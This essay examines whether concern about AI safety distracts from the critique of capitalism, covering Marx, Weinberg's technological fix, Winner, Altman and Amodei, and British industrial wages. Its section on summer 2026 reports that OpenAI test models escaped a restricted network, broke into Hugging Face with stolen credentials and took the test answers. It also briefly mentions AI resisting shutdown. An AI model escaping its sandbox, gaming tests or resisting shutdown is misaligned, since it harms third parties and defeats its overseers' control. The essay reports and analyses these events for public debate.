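# Is concern about AI safety a distraction from the critique of capitalism?

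## What is the dispute about, and who takes part?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build AI systems that can do human mental work. Some researchers, including people inside those companies, fear that such systems could escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Other writers, many of them on the political left, think this fear is itself harmful. They argue that it draws effort away from fighting exploitation, surveillance and inequality, or that it flatters the companies that build AI, or that the people who feel it are blaming a machine for what capitalism does. Their opponents, some of whom are also on the left, answer that how AI develops and how the economy is organized are a single political question. The argument has been in print for about a decade and became a loud public quarrel in September 2026.

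### The terms

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of mental work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar, met by a system that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter has a very similar definition, and its economic wording matters for this dispute. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete* in an American socialist magazine, a company that aims to build AGI is trying to turn capital into labour so that owners no longer depend on human workers. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may still have reason to worry about AGI.

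Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or society intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) connects the two by arguing that people will probably be able to build machines far better than themselves at the skills needed to take power, perhaps soon. Great ability does not guarantee decent aims, so such a machine could pursue something its makers never wanted. Whatever its aim, it would usually be more likely to succeed if nobody switched it off and it controlled more resources, which would put it in conflict with people.

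AI safety is the research field and movement that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. AI ethics is research and advocacy centred on the harms of existing systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Häggström, who places his own work mostly on the safety side, thinks the two differ mainly in emphasis. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it harms. They and Häggström also dislike the common labels "near-term" and "long-term". These labels can mislead, because bias will persist for the foreseeable future and many people at the leading companies expect the decisive moment for control of AI within years.

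The critique of capitalism is much older than concern about AI safety. Its proponents argue that private ownership of production and competition for profit cause exploitation, inequality and concentrated power. In the Marxist version, most people own no factories, land or data centres, so they must sell their working time to those who do, and the owners keep the difference between the value of what workers produce and what they are paid. Competition limits any single owner's ability to change this, because a firm that pays more or moves more slowly than its rivals risks losing to them. A kind owner therefore ends up behaving much like a greedy one. The winners accumulate wealth, which they can turn into political influence. Critics disagree about the remedy, with proposals ranging from stronger unions to the end of private ownership of industry, but they agree that the harm comes from the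 ordinary working of the system and that better-behaved executives would not remove it.

### Three versions of the distraction claim

"AI safety is a distraction" can mean at least three things, and people often slide between them in the course of one article.

The attention version holds that concern about superintelligence uses up money, talent or public attention that present problems need. The journalist Branko Marcetic makes this case in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026). His leading example is a US military analyst whose chatbot falsely reported nuclear-weapons components aboard a Chinese ship, leading American planes to take off before officials caught the mistake. The example shows that present AI is dangerous, but not that talk of extinction diverted attention from that danger. Showing that would require counting grants, jobs, news coverage and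 laws to see whether work on present harms shrank as warnings of extinction became more prominent.

According to the interest version, warnings about superintelligence benefit AI companies, whatever the speakers intend. The relevant evidence would be investment, lobbying records and the text of regulations. If a government responds to a warning by requiring a licence that only the largest firms can afford, the warning has benefited those firms, even if the person who gave it was sincere and right.

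According to the misdiagnosis version, people who fear superintelligence are really afraid of capitalism, and should oppose that instead. This is a claim about causes, so counting grants won't help settle it. If a publicly owned laboratory with no shareholders or competitors could still lose control of a machine it had built, then capitalism is at most part of the danger.

The three claims can be true or false in any combination. Extinction warnings might enrich OpenAI without costing AI ethics any grants. They might take funding away from AI ethics while describing a danger unrelated to profit. Or capitalism might be the real source of the danger, while the safety movement helps critics of capitalism by alarming people about AI companies.

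The attention version also raises the question of whether the risk is real, which Häggström thinks may matter more than the money. Calling something a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than whatever it draws attention from. Time spent on an imaginary risk is wasted even if nothing else goes short, but a real and large risk could justify some loss of attention elsewhere. Much of the dispute over resources is a disagreement about the risk itself.

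### Technology or politics

There is also an older disagreement underneath. Does social change come mainly through new technology, through political struggle, or only through both?

People who think steam engines and contraceptive pills changed societies more than any political party did tend to see the design of AI as the decision on which the others depend. Others credit strikes and legislation for the eight-hour day, and suspect that a new machine mostly strengthens whoever already holds power. A third view is that technology and politics can't be separated, because machines change what each political side can win, and politics determines which machines get built and who owns them.

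Bristow and colleagues describe a stereotype of the AI debate in which ethics people think the root of the problem is social and alignment people think it is technical. They challenge this caricature, finding that real members of both groups blame competitive pressure and weak accountability. Still, the caricature explains some of the bad temper between the groups. Someone who believes that only politics changes anything may see research on the goals of machines as an evasion, even if every paper is correct.

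### Who takes part

Lovely sorts the debate into worriers, critics and accelerationists. These categories are a fair start, but they don't show the split among socialists, which matters most for this question.

Safety advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want more research, regulation or a halt to development. They include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the danger, and employees of AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023 but continued to develop advanced AI, which is one reason critics find it hard to trust safety advocates as a group.

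Critics of present harms focus on what existing systems do to people, and many of them regard the extinction scenario as worthless. Meredith Whittaker, quoted by Häggström, dismissed it as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that current AI is elaborate autocomplete. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, is milder. It takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to the outsized share of the debate that superintelligence and AGI receive.

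The British author Richard Seymour gives the fullest socialist case for rejecting the warnings in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). He accepts that the people raising the alarm believe what they say. But he argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that talk of its terrible power signals to investors that the work deserves enormous sums. He calls this "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's 2021 term for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about a technology's power.

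Other socialists accept the warnings, or at least enough of them to act on. Leigh Phillips argues in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that past false alarms are no evidence against a real one, and that unions and state regulation should confront the danger together. Senator Bernie Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist, has announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Lovely's "reformers" hold a similar view: they treat present harms and possible catastrophes as products of the same competition and concentrated power. This camp was hard to find until recently. As recently as February, Kagan-Kans (2026) charged in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left as a movement had largely refused to engage seriously with AI. Some writers on the left make a case that doesn't depend on whether AI could cause extinction. The standfirst of Current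 Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* leaves that question open and objects to private companies having such power over the human future at all.

Accelerationists want AI built faster. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that delay causes deaths that medical breakthroughs would have prevented. Others cite China as a reason for speed. In *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (International Viewpoint, 2026), Dan La Botz counts President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, among the accelerationists. He lists Sanders with Elon Musk and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon as people who want to slow or regulate AI.

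People outside the left also make the distraction claim. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, used the attention version against the agenda of the British government's AI Safety Summit. According to DailyAI's *Nick Clegg* (2023), he said that time spent worrying about something remote leaves less for "stuff right here in front of you", by which he meant, above all, AI's effect on coming elections. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reports that in the same week Clegg likened the fears to past panics over video games and bicycles and warned against premature regulation. Meta had released a large model that July. A company can therefore have an interest in playing the danger down, and anyone who uses the interest version against people who warn of the danger should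 also apply it to those who dismiss it. Some people in the industry have also backed the interest version. Hogg quotes Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, as saying that large companies would find it convenient not to have to compete with freely available models.

### The summer of 2026

The events that brought the dispute to a head began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with their usual refusals loosened for the purpose. According to the account OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July, the models had no direct internet access, only a link to an internal server that supplied software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They broke in, partly with stolen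 credentials, and took the answers. La Botz counts 700 agents (copies of the models acting on their own), while Phillips puts the number above a thousand.

Experts disagreed about what to call OpenAI's Hugging Face hack. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said the system had simply cheated at a task it was given. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair for behaviour so far outside what OpenAI intended, though he saw no malicious goals in it. The known damage was small, but OpenAI had been warned. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on call had let the test continue. A safety researcher can read the episode as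 an early loss of control, a socialist can read it as a company cutting corners in a race, and the published facts allow both readings.

OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's announcement of escapes by its own models came about a week apart. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety, and that his warning was no "marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. Coxon's complaint was as much about competition as about machines, and a Marxist could agree with the part about competition. Seymour nevertheless called the risk "100 percent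 bullshit".

### Timeline

- September 2015: The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in the *London Review of Books*, criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, for leaving capitalism unexamined.
- 2015: OpenAI's founders set up the organisation to compete with Google's DeepMind, citing, among other reasons, the danger of extinction.
- December 2017: The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley's fear of superintelligence is a picture of capitalism.
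- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.
- May 2023: AI scientists and executives declared, in the words UTS (2023) quoted, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".
- June 2023: The editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today.
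- 1 November 2023: Clegg's remarks appeared as the British summit opened.
- April 2024: Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to a family of futurist movements with roots, they argued, in eugenics.
- June 2024: Häggström urged AI ethics and AI safety to unite against accelerationism.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon resigned from Anthropic.
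- 16 and 17 September 2026: Jacobin ran Seymour's attack on the warnings and, a day later, Phillips's defence of them.

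## Can a new technology do the work of political change?

The claim that concern about AI safety distracts from the critique of capitalism relies on an answer to this question, though the people who make the claim seldom state that answer. People were arguing over whether machines or political struggle bring about social change long before computers existed.

### Marx on machinery

Both camps quote Marx, often the same sentence. Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) attacked the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon for treating economic arrangements as timeless ideas. Marx replied that people produce their social relations just as they produce linen. When they acquire new means of production, they change how they earn their living and, with it, all their social relations. "The hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord," he wrote, and the steam-mill gives you society with the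 industrial capitalist.

Read on its own, the sentence expresses technological determinism, the view that technical change is the main cause of social change. Shaw (1979), in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, defends roughly that reading against most other scholars of Marx. On Shaw's account, a society has productive forces (tools, raw materials and people's capacity to work) and relations of production, which include who owns those forces. As the forces grow, the old form of ownership eventually gets in the way of using them well, the economy runs into trouble and people become dissatisfied. They don't want to give up what they have gained, so they change the ownership through a fight between classes, which the class that can put the new forces to use tends to win.

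Even this version gives machines a smaller role than the slogan does. Shaw counts skill, knowledge and experience among the productive forces and thinks they are probably the most important ones, so he concedes that the word "technological" is slightly inaccurate.

MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, points out that a thoroughgoing determinist has to believe both that machines change society and that nothing social explains why the machines changed. Some passages in Marx support the first belief, but the second is very hard to reconcile with the long discussion of factories in *Capital*, where class relations shape the machinery. Marx had already made a similar argument in 1847, in the same chapter as the mill sentence. He claimed that from 1825 onwards, almost all new inventions came out of clashes between workers and employers who wanted to devalue the workers' special skills: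 "After each new strike of any importance, there appeared a new machine." He also argued that machinery is no more a social relation than the ox that pulls a plough, whereas a factory, with its owner and wage workers, is one.

Marx's sentence about the mill is also poor history. MacKenzie cites work by the medievalist Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords who already held power tried to suppress hand-mills in favour of central water-mills, which made it easier to extract dues from the peasants.

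The other text that people cite is the "fragment on machines", a few pages of the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks from 1857 and 1858. Marx argues that an automatic machine has the skill a craftsman would need to use a tool built into it, so the worker only watches over it and prevents stoppages. Generations of scientific knowledge also go into the machine, and because the employer owns it, the worker meets that knowledge as "an alien power". Marx then becomes more hopeful. The more production depends on science, the less it depends on hours of labour. Capitalism still measures wealth in those hours while reducing the labour it depends on, so Marx concluded that capital "works towards its own dissolution".

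Heinrich (2013), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, advises against reading this as a promise that automation will end capitalism, as someone who trusts technology might. Marx was writing during the economic crisis of 1857, expecting revolts and afraid that his book would come too late to help them. He also lacked an adequate concept of relative surplus value, the extra profit that owners get when higher productivity shortens the part of the day in which workers cover their own wages. He developed that concept for *Capital*. It explains labour-saving machinery as an ordinary way to make money, which removes most of the support for the prediction of collapse.

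Marx also wrote in the fragment that even if machinery suits capital very well, it does not follow that capitalist ownership is the best arrangement for using it. Machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money. So the same machine could do different things for different owners, and people have to settle who owns it through politics.

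MacKenzie keeps part of both readings by suggesting that "determine" can mean to set limits as well as to compel. Steam power made some societies possible that hand-mills did not, and people then fought over which to have. This is probably the most defensible claim to take from Marx.

### Weinberg's technological fix

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government centre for nuclear research, made the best-known argument for using machines to avoid politics. He coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018). It means solving a social problem with a device so that people's behaviour or institutions need not change.

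Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argues that social problems are harder to solve than technical ones. A social problem exists because many people behave in ways that harm society, and solving it means persuading or forcing many of them to stop. He called this social engineering and thought it slow and frustrating. Solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, for example, organizing the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg would therefore try a technology wherever it could solve a social problem without the need to change many people's minds.

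Weinberg's leading example was poverty. Marxists had wanted to abolish profit, which meant coercing or converting the people who received it. Mass production had instead made more than enough goods to go around, though their distribution remained unfair by Marxist standards. On war, he said he would back the weapons technologists over the preachers, because religious leaders had failed to make people good, while the hydrogen bomb had made large wars suicidal. He had high hopes for the contraceptive coil because a woman decides on it only once, whereas the pill requires a decision every day. For water shortages he proposed nuclear desalination, so that Californians could keep their lawns and swimming pools and nobody would have to take water from anyone else. He also adopted the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's idea that safer cars would save lives faster than teaching people to drive carefully.

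Weinberg mentioned, as a "really fanciful" fix, giving free air conditioning to every Black family in Watts, a district of Los Angeles, on the theory that hot weather brings riots. He had taken the idea more seriously than "fanciful" suggests. Technology and Society's *Book Review* of Johnston's *Techno-Fixers* recounts that after the Watts riots of August 1965 Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science adviser proposing air conditioners for slum dwellers. Police brutality had set off the riots. Cooler homes might have kept some people indoors, but they would not have changed how the police behaved.

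Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them, and that they often replace one social problem with another. The peace that the bomb imposed was fragile, and he thought it could not last unless the gap between rich and poor nations closed. "Technology will never replace social engineering," he wrote, but it could give reformers more options and more time. As IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) reports, he was cautious about fixes when he wrote for social scientists and optimistic when he addressed engineering graduates. He also had to find work for his own institution, and his essay ends by asking the government to assign social problems to its laboratories.

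Sixty years on, Weinberg's examples have a mixed record. Safer cars saved a great many lives, but American manufacturers widely adopted safety features only after a 1966 law let the government set standards. India's campaign to fit women with contraceptive coils faltered within a few years, partly because many had bleeding and got no proper follow-up care, and in 1976 the government turned to mass sterilization, much of it coerced. The giant nuclear desalting plants that Weinberg expected within twenty years were not built, though Israel now gets much of its drinking water from the sea by other means. He had hoped that an Israeli desalting plant would help steady the peace by making the country's neighbours less determined to wreck its Jordan River project, but the wars continued even after Israel began desalting seawater.

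### Politics inside the machine

Weinberg treated a device as a neutral way to avoid a dispute. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner denied that a device could be neutral. He argued that the design of a machine or a building can settle a dispute in one group's favour as firmly as a law can, and for longer, because people eventually stop noticing the design.

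Winner's most famous example is also his weakest. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road system, supposedly made the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers could not reach the beaches. *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (Joerges 1999) traces the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on interviews with one of Moses's engineers and with a regional planner who had once measured a bridge with his arm. Joerges calls the story "counterfactual". The authorities barred buses from the parkways anyway. Joerges also shows that scholars embellished the story as they repeated it. One German article describes Moses as an architect and the parkways as the only roads to the sea.

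A better example in Winner's essay is the McCormick reaper works in Chicago, which installed expensive new iron-moulding machines in the mid-1880s. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, and an engineer judging them by their castings would have called them a failure. The company gave them up after about three years, but by then they had served to break the skilled moulders' union. The case illustrates Marx's remark about strikes and machines.

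A new technology can concentrate an industry in fewer hands without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that was too expensive for small farms. Winner reported that the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and that some 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. The researchers were only trying to pick tomatoes efficiently, but they worked within a system in which large growers had the money to buy what they invented.

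Winner also made a more contestable claim, that some technologies need a particular kind of politics no matter who owns them. An atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command, so even a democracy has to keep a small authoritarian organization to control it. If that holds for nuclear weapons, public ownership would not remove the need for such an organization.

Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born critic of the technology industry, objects at an earlier stage. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) he popularized the word "solutionism" for the habit of recasting a complicated social situation as a neat problem with a computable answer, often before anyone has established what the problem is. One of his examples is BinCam, a research project that put a smartphone under the lid of a household bin. The phone photographed the rubbish, workers hired online rated the household's recycling, and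 the scores were posted on Facebook. Morozov was willing to suppose that such a device increases recycling, but he worried that people would come to recycle for points and lose the habit of thinking about why recycling matters and what else would have to change.

Morozov's critique is a sound warning against skipping the debate about ends, but it is less helpful for deciding which technologies to refuse. A vaccine also gets around a social problem without reforming anybody, and a parent whose child has measles is not helped by a discussion of how society frames disease. The critique is strongest where people disagree about what is wrong, as they do about work and inequality but much less about cancer.

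### Radicals who start from technology

Some people who want to overturn the existing order have put technology at the centre of their plans. Shulamith Firestone, who helped found several radical feminist groups in New York, published *The Dialectic of Sex* in 1970. Marx and Engels had traced oppression to property, but she traced it further back, to the biology of childbearing. She argued that pregnancy and the care of infants had made women dependent on men in nearly every known society. Equal laws would therefore not be enough to free them, she thought, but reproduction outside the body might be. Just as Marx wanted workers to seize the means of production, she wanted women to seize control of reproduction, including the clinics and the new techniques. She also wanted machines to take over most other labour.

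Firestone called for women to seize control of reproduction, a point often forgotten by critics who remember her artificial wombs. She warned that any attempt to free people through technology was suspect while the existing society, with its overwhelmingly male scientists, controlled that technology. The contraceptive pill is probably the closest test of her view. American regulators approved it in 1960, and it changed what women could plan for. But the Supreme Court did not strike down bans on contraception for married couples until 1965, or for unmarried people until 1972, so for years the pill's effect on a woman's life depended on where she lived and whether she was married.

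The left accelerationists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams gave automation a similar role. In their 2013 manifesto and then in *Inventing the Future* (2015), they complained that the left had retreated into protest camps and local projects that could not challenge global capitalism. They wanted the left to demand full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income, and to attack the belief that people must earn their living by suffering. They also argued that cheap labour gives employers little reason to buy machines, so political action to raise pay and strengthen workers would speed up automation. They wrote in the manifesto that technology is necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action".

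The obvious difficulty is that Srnicek and Williams needed a strong movement to be in place by the time machines took over the work. If companies automate first, workers lose the threat of a strike when they most need it, and full automation arrives without the basic income.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, wanted technology for the opposite purpose. In *The Education of a Libertarian*, an essay published by the Cato Institute in April 2009, he wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". He thought voters would never choose the unrestricted capitalism he favoured, so libertarians should look for an escape "from politics in all its forms" in cyberspace, in outer space or in floating settlements on the ocean. He recalled that PayPal had begun with the hope of creating a currency beyond the reach of governments. He thought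 technology was in a deadly race with politics and would not win by itself, but that one person might decide the outcome by building the right machinery.

Thiel's later career is some evidence against his essay. PayPal became a regulated payments company. Palantir, a data-analysis firm he co-founded, sells to armies, police forces and spy agencies. He gave money to Donald Trump's campaign in 2016 and at least ten million dollars to support J. D. Vance's run for the Senate in 2022. Thiel had more resources than almost any other libertarian, yet he found that he needed the state, or at least that influencing it was a better use of his money than building a floating city.

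Many on the left suspect that a wish to escape from voters, like Thiel's, lies behind all talk of technology-led change. That is a poor description of Firestone, who expected machines to make new freedoms possible and expected a struggle over who would get them.

### What Altman and Amodei leave to politics

The heads of two leading AI companies have each written an essay about the good that AI could do. Both essays claim less about politics than critics often assume when they read them as technological fixes on an enormous scale.

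In *Moore's Law for Everything*, published in March 2021, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero as machines took over more work, making housing, education, food and clothes steadily cheaper. The title refers to the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Altman expected AI to reduce scarcity, but not to share out the wealth it created. "We need technology to create more wealth, and policy to fairly distribute it," he wrote. He expected power to shift from labour to capital, and most people to end up worse off than they were if policy did not adapt.

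Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5 percent of the land's value in cash. The fund would distribute all of it to adult citizens. American companies were worth about $50 trillion at the time, and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would roughly double in ten years, allowed for the tax's effect on prices, and calculated that each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year.

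This is social engineering, in Weinberg's sense, on a large scale, and Altman said little about who would force it through. He hoped that people who owned a share of every company would want the companies to thrive. But the tax has to get past the current owners just as, on his own forecast, they are gaining power over everyone else. He has since restated the worry without solving it. In *Three Observations* (February 2025) he wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention, and he raised the idea of giving everyone on Earth a budget of computing power. In *The Gentle Singularity*, four months later, he accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and trusted that a much richer world could consider policies that seem impossible now.

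Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more exact in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagined AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what intelligence could and could not speed up. Experiments take time, data can be scarce, and people obstruct things or have to give permission. He was most optimistic about biology, where he thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. That might mean preventing or curing nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancers, preventing Alzheimer's and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He also hoped for cures for most mental illness.

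He was less confident about politics. AI might help poor countries grow extremely fast, but corruption and weak institutions could keep the benefits from arriving. He saw no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy, since it can improve propaganda and surveillance as easily as medicine. He wanted a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and use the lead, which is a political strategy and a risky one. On work, he thought the present economic system might eventually stop making sense, and that a basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

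Amodei has since become gloomier about this. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he argued for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular. He also listed those companies, including his own, among the actors that might gain too much power.

So both men leave disease or scarcity to the machine and distribution to government. Weinberg made the same division in 1966. A socialist can reasonably object that the division is too clean, because the people who build and own the machine will also lobby the government. Neither essay answers this convincingly. But the objection is about who controls AI, and it gives no reason to think AI is unimportant.

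In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, also rejects the clean division, but for a different reason. He thinks the central problem of this century is how civilization and technology change each other. He expects that if discovery continues under "our existing institutions of technocratic capitalism", someone will eventually find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple method by which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Superintelligence, he expects, would lead to that discovery sooner. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would not remove this danger, because it might obey a dictator or a doomsday cult. Alignment alone would therefore be an incomplete fix of the kind Weinberg described.

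Nielsen thinks institutions can't do everything either. Whether a discovery is ruinous depends partly on what else exists at the time, such as immunity to a disease, or a missile shield that works before many countries have missiles. But a few recipes might be so hard for any society to defend against that the only protection would be never to develop them. Nielsen admits he gives no detailed argument that such recipes exist, but if they do, a socialist government would have to worry about them too.

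### British wages in the industrial revolution

All sides cite Britain's early industrialization, because the machines plainly worked but most workers waited a long time to benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen set out the figures in a 2009 article and called the delay "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester in the 1840s.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
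|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

For sixty years, pay rose about a quarter as fast as output and profits took a growing share of national income, but over the next sixty years pay rose faster than output.

Allen explains the pause in wage growth with almost no reference to politics. The new technology required a great deal of capital, for mills and machines and for the towns around them. In his model, capital was scarce because only property owners saved much, so they earned high returns on it. They reinvested their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital per worker for wages to grow along with output. If he is right, the pause would have ended even without strikes. Someone who trusts technology to improve workers' lives could find this reassuring, though two generations of workers lived and died while wages lagged behind output.

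The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give a different account in *Power and Progress* (2023). Early textile machinery mostly replaced skilled workers or let employers hire children instead, and the law kept workers weak. Parliament banned unions in 1799 and 1800, and employers could have a worker jailed for leaving a job. They argue that pay improved later because railways and other new industries created tasks that needed people, and because workers gained enough power, through unions and eventually the vote, to claim a share of what they produced.

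The dates only partly fit this account. Wages were rising in the 1840s and 1850s, while most urban working men could not vote until 1867 and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. But Parliament had repealed the ban on unions in 1824, and in the 1840s it limited the working day of women and children in textile mills to ten hours and ended the tariffs that kept bread expensive. Politics may have helped from the start without being the whole cause. War with France had pushed up food prices until 1815, and the population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, which would have held wages down under almost any government.

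Gregory Clark, another economic historian, doubts that the pause was so severe. Using a long series of builders' wages and a new price index, he estimated in 2005 that real wages grew considerably faster in these decades than Allen's figures imply. Allen replied that Clark's price index was flawed and that correcting it removed most of the extra growth. If Clark is nearer the truth, the average worker waited less time for wages to rise. Even then, the machines replaced handloom weavers, not builders, and the weavers' pay collapsed whichever index one uses.

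In the 1820s Manchester's cotton spinners were well paid and often went on strike. After one strike, the mill owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts to build a spinning machine that could run without spinners. He built the self-acting mule, which is very likely one of the inventions Marx had in mind when he wrote about strikes. But the economist William Lazonick showed in 1979 that the mule did not do what the owners wanted. The spinners stayed on as "minders" of the new machines, kept their authority over the boys who assisted them, and built one of the strongest unions in the country.

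Class conflict led to the invention of the self-acting mule, but organized workers kept it from determining who held power in the mill. They could do this because the mule still needed someone to run it. The wage recovery Allen describes also depended on this, because more machinery raises pay only as long as machines need workers. Economists drop that assumption when they model wages under full automation.

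## Is the danger of AI really the danger of capitalism?

People who hold the misdiagnosis version of the distraction claim think the companies that own a superintelligence would be more dangerous than the superintelligence itself, just as Manchester's cotton spinners had more to fear from the mill owners than from the self-acting spinning mule. Some of them argue by analogy, because the runaway machine that safety researchers describe behaves a lot like a company. Others argue that competition for profit gives companies a reason to be careless with whatever they build. Writers often treat the two arguments as one, but the second can be sound even if the first isn't.

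### The strawberry-picking machine

In the summer of 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilization. A few months earlier, he had given *Vanity Fair* the example of an AI that is set to pick strawberries and keeps redesigning itself to pick more. Eventually it finds that the best method is to destroy civilization and turn the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. It does this because people occupy land where strawberries could grow, and not out of hostility toward them.

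In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argued that so many technologists took this story seriously, though most people find it absurd, because they already worked for something similar. A technology start-up tries to grow exponentially and crush its competitors until it has a monopoly, "oblivious to the possibility of negative consequences". When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the repayments directly from their earnings.

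Chiang had long found it odd that the AIs in such stories could solve problems beyond any human but never stopped to ask whether they were doing the right thing, as most adults have. Psychologists call this kind of self-knowledge "insight", and Chiang then noticed that corporations lack it too. The people who run them can presumably reflect, but under capitalism they aren't rewarded for it and learn to let the market decide what is good. Chiang therefore argued that Musk and Bill Gates are describing their own attitude when they imagine a machine that stops at nothing, and that Silicon Valley had created "a devil in their own image".

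This is a charge of projection, or attributing one's own traits to others, rather than of dishonesty. Chiang considered the idea that the concern was a self-interested distraction, but rejected it because Mark Zuckerberg, who had much to gain from a distraction, was complacent about AI. Chiang wanted companies to reconsider how they practise capitalism, "not to abandon capitalism completely".

He made the point more broadly in Ezra Klein's podcast interview *Ted Chiang* (2021). Klein asked about the fear that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and Chiang replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought people would fear new technology much less if the whole world had Denmark's health care, child care and social safety net. This thought experiment works well for his own examples, in which companies cut costs by laying people off and making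 life harder. It doesn't answer Klein's question, because better social services would not help anyone control a superintelligent machine.

Denmark is also a capitalist country, with private firms and a stock exchange. Pennington (2023) quotes Chiang as saying that his target is the growing concentration of wealth, "which may or may not be an intrinsic property of capitalism". Chiang offers less support for ending private ownership of industry than his most quoted sentence suggests.

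In the same month as Chiang's essay, the British science-fiction writer Charles Stross gave a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. The published text, *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial persons in law, and from 1844 anyone in Britain could register one for a fee. A company has to bring in revenue to survive, whatever its declared goal. Häggström makes the same point about machines, which would seek resources whatever their aim. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

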